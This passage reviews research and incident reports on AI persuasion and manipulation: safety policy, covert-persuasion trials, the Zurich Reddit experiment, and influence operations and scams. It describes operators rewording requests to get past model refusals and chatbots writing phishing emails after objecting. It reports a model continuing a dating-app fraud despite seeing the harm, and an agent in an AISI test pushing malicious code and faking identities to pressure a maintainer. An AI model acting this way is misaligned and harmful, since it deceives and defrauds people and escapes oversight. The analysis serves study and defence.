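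OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its policy documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The framework defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

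### The EU's ban

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included harmful manipulation as one of four main categories in a sample framework for companies following the code.

Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

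Akbulut and colleagues measured less serious outcomes because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. Their evidence can therefore show that a system uses manipulative techniques and that people's choices change, but not that the result is serious enough for the ban to apply. They had hoped to find a strong link between cues and outcomes, which would let developers predict harm from a model's behaviour before release. They didn't find one, so counting cues can't show that the result is serious enough either.

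### Is manipulation a severe risk?

The best argument for treating it as one is that even a small effect matters across millions of conversations, and the experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that many people would not notice the manipulation. Some outcomes, such as an election result, are also hard to undo. Monitoring after release doesn't cover copies of open-weight models running on private machines, which is a reason to measure the danger beforehand.

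The best argument against strict limits is that nobody has shown how the effects measured in these experiments would lead to harm on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Advertisers and propagandists already manipulate people without AI. The measured effects also vary with the topic, the task and the comparison group, so a developer can't judge from a single test whether a model is safe to release. Strict limits could also obstruct useful persuasion, such as advice to stop smoking. Google DeepMind recommends against security measures that would substantially slow innovation in this area, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

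Much of the disagreement is about reach, or how many people a campaign can get to listen. Suppose a campaign talks to a share r of voters and moves a net share s of them from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by 2rs. If r is 10% and s is 2%, the gap changes by 0.4 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. If r is 50%, it changes by 2 points. Laboratory studies provide estimates of s, but they can't show how many people would listen.

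The case for continuing to test models for manipulation is stronger than the case for a fixed threshold that would stop a release. OpenAI could reasonably conclude in 2025 that persuasion did not meet its criteria. But its framework also has a research category for risks that nobody can yet measure well, and manipulation seems to belong there.

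## An eight-week trial of hidden persuasion

Most persuasion experiments measure how well a chatbot persuades people who have agreed to discuss a topic, but not how often that topic would come up in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

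Eight weeks of this barely changed their views, while a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect. The trial is good evidence that laboratory results overstate what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for political advice.

### Design of the trial

The researchers built a platform that resembled popular commercial chatbots and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI could bring a description of their preferences written by their usual chatbot.

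For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims. This habituation period mattered because people may trust a familiar chatbot more than one they first use in a survey. Average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, or arms:

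| Arm | Participants | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the person's view of UBI | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Chatbot argues against the person's view of UBI |

The model had a secret instruction to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. A second model looked for insertions that seemed forced, and the platform deleted those in the last paragraph of a reply.

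Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. AI companies also have a plausible interest in promoting it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### Getting the topic to come up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion arm to encounter UBI at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The team then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. All three arms got both changes, so the arms still differed only in the secret instruction.

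By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion arm had encountered the topic. The chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations, even though participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten.

Velez and colleagues see this as a natural limit on hidden persuasion, because a chatbot can't keep raising a subject without arousing suspicion. But the provider partly controls that limit. Two ordinary-looking features nearly doubled exposure in about three weeks, and a company could design such features to increase exposure deliberately.

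### The tenfold gap

Hidden persuasion moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the effect is barely statistically significant, and only in a test for movement in one direction. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

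The researchers also treated their question about a $1,500 monthly payment as an imaginary ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

All the participants came from the same pool, so the gap can't be due to laboratory studies recruiting a different kind of person. Timing probably explains some of it, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old.

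In a later analysis, the researchers found a hidden-persuasion effect of 0.099 among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation within 24 hours of the final survey. When they widened the window to seven days, the effect was 0.059. This difference is consistent with the effect fading, but the comparison is less reliable than the main one because the groups depend on how people happened to use the chatbot. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

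#### Does missed exposure explain it?

If 40% of the hidden-persuasion arm never encountered UBI and did not change their views, the remaining 60% must account for the whole average effect. The effect per exposed person is then

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06

This is still only about a sixth of 0.36, so missed exposure explains part of the gap but not most of it. The division depends on several assumptions:

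- The secret instruction affected only people who encountered UBI. This would be false if it also slanted the chatbot's answers about, say, welfare without mentioning UBI.
- The chatbot did not raise UBI in the other two arms. This seems close to true for persuasion, since fewer than 1% of those participants had a conversation in which it argued against their view.
- The instruction did not stop anyone from encountering UBI who otherwise would have.

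The result is also an average that counts someone who saw one passing mention the same as someone who saw several arguments. Velez and colleagues repeated the calculation, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.136, is well below the effect of the open conversation.

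Most of the remaining gap could come from how little the chatbot wrote about UBI. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in the open one. This fits with how Hackenburg and colleagues explained AI's lead over expert debaters, which was that the AI supplied more information.

More frequent exposure did not seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI could come up. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. This is a weak test, though, because the whole arm averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably.

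### What the trial leaves open

The trial covered only UBI, an issue that few people feel strongly about. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election, where people's views are harder to change. But an election might give a chatbot far more chances to persuade people than UBI did.

A determined company could also do more than the researchers did, by having the chatbot argue at greater length, favouring slanted sources, or training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. Users might notice, since some noticed even the mild version. Compared with the control arm, people in the hidden-persuasion arm were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and to think it was trying to persuade them (0.13), and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11).

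Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers by using hidden persuasion. But participants did not send significantly fewer messages during the trial, and their trust in the platform did not fall, so the evidence for this conclusion is what they said they would do. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

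Eight weeks is short compared with how long someone might use the same assistant. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but they weren't precise enough to track an effect this small.

#### People who ask for advice

The trial leaves the most doubt about people who raise a political question themselves, because they give the chatbot an opening to persuade them and pay attention to its answer. A shorter experiment during the habituation period suggests that hidden steering can work in that situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

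The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and had nearly disappeared by the final survey. The persuasion was hidden in both experiments, but it worked considerably better when the topic was certain to come up.

Such conversations seem to be a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. That is still 10,000 requests for every 100 million conversations. People who bring up politics also tend to follow it closely and have firmer views, which could make them harder to persuade.

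### Grok and the problem of being noticed

A much clumsier case of steering involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it answered unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

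xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, which had directed the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised safeguards to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on the software site GitHub.

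Grok raised the subject whether or not it was relevant, which exposed many users to the message but also made the steering obvious within hours. Nobody measured whether the steering changed anyone's beliefs. The episode shows that changing one set of instructions can alter what a chatbot tells a very large audience. It can't show how common steering is, because people may notice only the clumsy attempts.

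Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch subtle steering by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This would work best against a slant that is the same for everyone. In their own trial, the chatbot argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, so an auditor would have needed to pose as users with different views. Publishing system prompts also helps, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training.

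### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike Velez and colleagues' participants, had not agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Members post an opinion for others to challenge, and they award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider.

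The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. Each produced 16 draft comments, and another model picked the best one.

| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had a profile of the person, inferred from their past posts | 18.0% |
| AI that had only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
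| Human users | 2.7% |

The researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison among the three AI versions is reasonably sound because the researchers assigned posts to versions at random. As in AISI's experiments, personalization added very little.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, while the AI answered posts that the researchers had filtered and assigned. The human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, but each AI comment had ranked highest of 16 drafts. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because users later deleted them. If people were more or less likely to delete a post after an unpersuasive exchange, the remaining 478 would give a misleading rate.

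The Decoder counts 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. Its totals may include follow-up comments and posts that the researchers excluded, so the higher rates could still be right, but they depend heavily on which comments one counts. A delta is also a public concession on a site where people come to have their views challenged, so it may reflect only a small change of mind or courtesy.

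Some of the AI's success may have come from lies about who was writing. The accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An invented life story can make an argument more convincing, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the argument itself.

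#### Ethical failures

The people who talked to these accounts had not given informed consent, and the community's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI in their instructions that users had consented. The team said a researcher had reviewed every comment to prevent harm, but the accounts still posted comments that used invented identities.

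The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and began legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, so outsiders have little more than a short summary to judge.

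Linch, a writer for the research organization Forethought, argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the deception made the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. Linch also points out that OpenAI's tests had ranked GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas the Reddit accounts reached about the 98th. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what a model can do. But the two tests aren't very comparable, because OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments, while the Zurich team counted deltas and chose the best draft from a system that used several models.

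### Why hasn't AI persuasion appeared at scale?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects of AI persuasion are not visible outside the laboratory. They should be if AI is more persuasive than the best human debaters and any campaign can buy it. Besides the poor results of known covert campaigns, the main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026.

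Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Polls before the election underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas one would expect them to have underestimated the Republicans if the advertisements had produced a late swing. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every thousand contacted.

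Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot as a source. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also considers getting someone's attention harder than persuading them once they are listening. AISI accepts that it is unclear how many people would choose to have the long, detailed conversations that worked best in its experiments.

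The texting figures support this argument better than the election results do. An AI-made advertisement is not a conversation, so its failure is little evidence about persuasive conversation. Many things affect an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were also trying to hear from more voters, so even the texting was not purely an attempt to persuade.

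Even a small effect could decide a close vote. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved a net 1% of its users from one side to the other, the gap between the two sides would change by 1 percentage point. The results of Velez and colleagues' trial are compatible with an effect of that size, and also with no effect.

AISI is more cautious than Tadepalli about what real cases can show. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), it lists reports of extremists, state-linked groups and others using AI to influence people, but notes that these examples don't show how effective the influence is. The same caution applies to the failures, because a campaign that worked unnoticed would not be on either list.

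Linch agrees that AI persuasion has had little visible effect so far, and gives that more weight than the experiments. Linch estimates that current systems, as persuaders, are between an average person and an average professional. The disagreement is mostly about the future. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than any human.

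Getting people's attention might also become easier as AI becomes more useful. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the simplest way to persuade people is to show them truthfully that something is in their interest. A very capable AI could be good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the AI, so people would have more reason to listen to it than to read a campaign's text messages. The people it persuades might be better off, but whoever runs the system would still choose which beneficial actions to suggest.

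## Reported use in influence operations and fraud

AI companies regularly publish accounts of people who used their models to deceive others. These accounts are good evidence of what the operators tried to do and how much they produced, but they rarely show whether anyone believed the output. Most operators needed no elaborate jailbreak, because what they asked for looked like ordinary writing, editing or conversation.

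### More content, lower cost and better persuasion

A language model can help a deceiver produce more messages, produce each one more cheaply, and make each target more likely to fall for the deception. Reports often merge these effects, although greater volume and lower costs can do a great deal of harm even if the messages are no more persuasive.

Suppose a scammer contacts N people at a cost of c each, a share p of them pay, and the average victim loses v. The profit is

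N(pv − c)

If one in 1,000 people contacted pays a scammer, and the average payment is $1,000, the scam brings in an average of $1 per contact. At a cost of $2 per contact, it loses money. If a model cuts the cost to 10 cents, the same scam earns 90 cents per contact without being any more persuasive. It would still make money if the model were only half as persuasive as the person it replaced.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly argues that automating hacking makes more targets worth attacking, because it cuts an attacker's costs and leaves the likely gains much the same.

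### Three influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's report describes nine, including a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic and a French company's network of fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister.

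| | Campaign against Takaichi | Central African radio | Fake news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A user associated with Chinese law enforcement, as part of a larger team | A Russian speaker in Bangui, whom Anthropic links to the Wagner Group's influence branch | LKM Company, an advertising agency in France |
| What the model did | Refused to plan the campaign, but later edited a report on it | Wrote scripts, posts, briefings and staff contracts | Wrote articles and gave real ones a political slant |
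| Audience | Almost none that OpenAI could find | Radio listeners, Telegram users and readers of local news | Few real readers |
| How the company found it | OpenAI doesn't say what led it to the account, but it matched the user's reports to posts online | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | Anthropic's continuing investigations in the region |
| Safeguards | Blocked the planning but not the editing | Blocked some requests, which the operator then reworded | Anthropic mentions no refusals |
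| Reasoning model | The user claimed that colleagues had tried DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic doesn't say | Anthropic doesn't say |

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category One is for material that stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic put the radio operation in Category Four and the fake news sites in Category Two. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a high rating is not evidence that the material changed anyone's mind.

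The Chinese campaign evidently went ahead without ChatGPT. The user asked for a plan in mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused, and by the end of the month the user wanted help polishing a report on the same campaign. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the user's colleagues had tried R1. If they did, they apparently ran it on their own machines, where no provider could intervene.

The campaign's memes and videos attracted very few views. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four. According to the user's own figures for the wider programme, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

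The radio operation had a much larger audience, but the station had been broadcasting long before the operator used Claude. All Eyes on Wagner reports that the Russian mercenary organization created and funded the station in 2017. The size of its audience is therefore little evidence of how persuasive Claude's scripts were.

The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in a system for scoring staff, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept using it.

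Rewording a request this way takes no technical skill, and other operators did the same. In Malaysia, the people behind an election-manipulation platform negotiated milder wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation. Google has also seen people pose as students or researchers to get restricted information.

The French network's roughly 70 sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached almost no one. They sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. An honest editor might also ask a model to adapt an article for new readers, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time has little evidence of misuse. Comparing the sites gave clearer evidence, since on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each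 other.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that influence operators were using AI to research, write and translate material, but it had not found this material in circulation and saw no breakthrough in the campaigns' capabilities.

#### Followers and wording

Another case in OpenAI's report gives some idea of how much a post's text affects its reach. An operator connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

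OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are a small sample, and view counts don't measure persuasion, but wording is unlikely to explain most of a 2,600-fold difference in views between posts from the same batch.

Posts like these are also very different from the extended conversations that worked best in persuasion experiments. One operation came closer to those conversations. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved.

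This impersonation exploited trust between people who already knew each other, whereas everyone in AISI's contests talked to a stranger, so it could have been more persuasive than the experiments suggest. But Anthropic has no measure of whether the conversations changed anyone's views, so the case adds little to the debate about AI's political effects.

### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds trust over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model could build that trust. Over seven days, participants exchanged messages with human operators and with a model posing as a person. They trusted the model more (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with a request from the model, compared with 18% for the human operators.

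*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) calls this direct evidence that AI already outperforms people at sustained trust-building. The finding is the best evidence so far that a model can raise the success rate per target, which volume and cost figures don't measure. But it comes from only one week of conversation, and complying with a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings.

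The researchers also ran the scam dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, so nobody had to defeat the filters. Most messages in such a conversation are probably harmless when read alone, since the danger lies in what the scammer plans to do later. The study's summary doesn't identify the model, so the result isn't evidence that reasoning in particular helps a scammer.

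#### A network of dating apps

Anthropic found a fraud in which a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude controlled about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Users who had used up their quota had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

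A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 6,720 messages in two weeks. At that rate, the studio would have needed about 350 people to match Claude's output. The studio still recruited some people for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine.

The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the payment scheme was not visible in the conversations. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but continued.

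This is the clearest case here of a model reasoning during a fraud. As in self-jailbreaking, the model recognized a problem and still complied, but Anthropic doesn't report the kind of invented excuse that Yong and Bach found. The figures are good evidence that AI let the studio hold more conversations with fewer workers. They don't show that Claude was better than human workers at getting money out of each person, because they include neither a comparison with human-run profiles nor a record of what users spent.

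#### People and models working together

OpenAI also found a scam that used both an AI chatbot and human workers. Its operators, very likely in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men and drew them in with paid advertisements. The chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and workers using ChatGPT later pressed the men to make increasingly large payments for a series of "tasks".

The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to help with accounts and daily reports. This probably lowered the cost of running the scam even where it didn't affect the victims' decisions. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case and doesn't say whether the scammers used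 a reasoning model.

### Phishing emails for older people

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), reporters tried to get six major chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. They and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, tested some of the emails.

The reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Those nine came from five of the chatbots. According to MediaPost, 108 older Americans took part as unpaid volunteers, about 11% of them clicked, and five of the nine emails drew clicks.

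The test shows that chatbot-written emails can be convincing enough for a scam, although a click is only the first step towards losing money. About 12 of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked, so the rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The result is a poor estimate of what an average chatbot email would achieve, because the nine emails were chosen as the most promising. Chatbots wrote all nine, so the test can't show whether they were more persuasive than human scammers.

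The safeguards were easy to get past. Malwarebytes reports that most of the chatbots at first objected and warned the user not to send the emails to real people, but eventually complied. The reporters also got advice on the best time of day to send them. Accounts of the test don't give the model versions, and several of the chatbots offered both reasoning and ordinary models, so the role of reasoning is unclear.

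### What fraud statistics can show

Among people aged 60 and over, reported losses were 43% higher in 2024 than in 2023 and complaints were 46% higher, according to FBI figures cited by Malwarebytes. The average loss per complaint in this group therefore fell by about 2%. Across all ages, reported losses rose by about 33% while the number of complaints fell slightly, so the average loss rose.

The figures for older people roughly fit the idea that cheaper messages let scammers reach more people without taking more from each, but the figures for all ages don't. Changes in the number of scammers, or in victims' willingness to report scams, could also explain either result. Neither set of figures separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

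Measuring whether scams have become more persuasive requires knowing how many people received a message and ignored it. Few of those people file a complaint, so even perfect complaint figures would not be enough. If complaints double, scammers may have doubled their success rate, or they may have contacted twice as many people with the same success rate.

### What company reports leave out

Companies can report only the operations they catch, and a deception that works may never be discovered. Suppose 20 of 100 operations succeed, and companies catch 10% of the successful ones and half of the failures. They would catch two successes and 40 failures. Readers of their reports would conclude that about 5% of operations succeed, when the true figure is 20%.

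Reported cases could also overstate the success rate, because a successful operation may be larger and easier to notice. If 20 of 100 operations succeeded, and companies caught half of the successes and 10% of the failures, successes would make up 10 of 18 reported cases, or 56%. Without knowing the two detection rates, nobody can work out the true success rate from the reports.

Some of the people in these reports were careless. A few scam workers in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. More careful operators are presumably harder to find, and those who run open-weight models privately leave no records with a provider.

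Using a hosted model can also expose an operation that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written the posts promoting the site, but not its articles.

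Anthropic says that it selected notable and novel examples, not typical ones. It cannot track most material once operators publish it elsewhere, and it stops some operations before they can reach an audience. A low Breakout rating may therefore mean that the operation was ineffective or that Anthropic caught it early.

A company may also have a stake in the subject it reports on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that criticized American data centres and technology policy, and a related network that spread false claims about ChatGPT's handling of user data. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts. OpenAI's interest in these debates makes independent evidence more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. In the Central African case, investigators had identified the people involved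 independently of Anthropic.

### Manipulation nobody requested

AISI had a more complete view of its own test in July 2026 because it could review every run. IT Brief UK reports that AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models that had access to live online services. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project. It then created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. AISI told Pinsent Masons and other outlets that it knew of no real-world harm.

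This differs from misuse. In an influence operation or a scam, a person chooses to deceive someone and uses a model to do it. Here, AISI asked the agent to solve a technical challenge, and the agent chose deception as a way to solve it. A filter that looks for malicious users would not help, because the user had no malicious purpose. Developers would need to restrict or monitor the agent's actions, for example by requiring a person to approve them before it creates an account or contacts anyone.

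The attack failed because the maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused to approve it despite the pressure. The incident is evidence about Mythos 5's propensity to manipulate, but a single failed attempt is only weak evidence about how well the model manipulates people. AISI's count of 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%, includes every kind of action outside the task, so it is not a rate of manipulation. The news accounts don't describe the agent's chain of thought, so it is unclear from them how much reasoning contributed to the plan.
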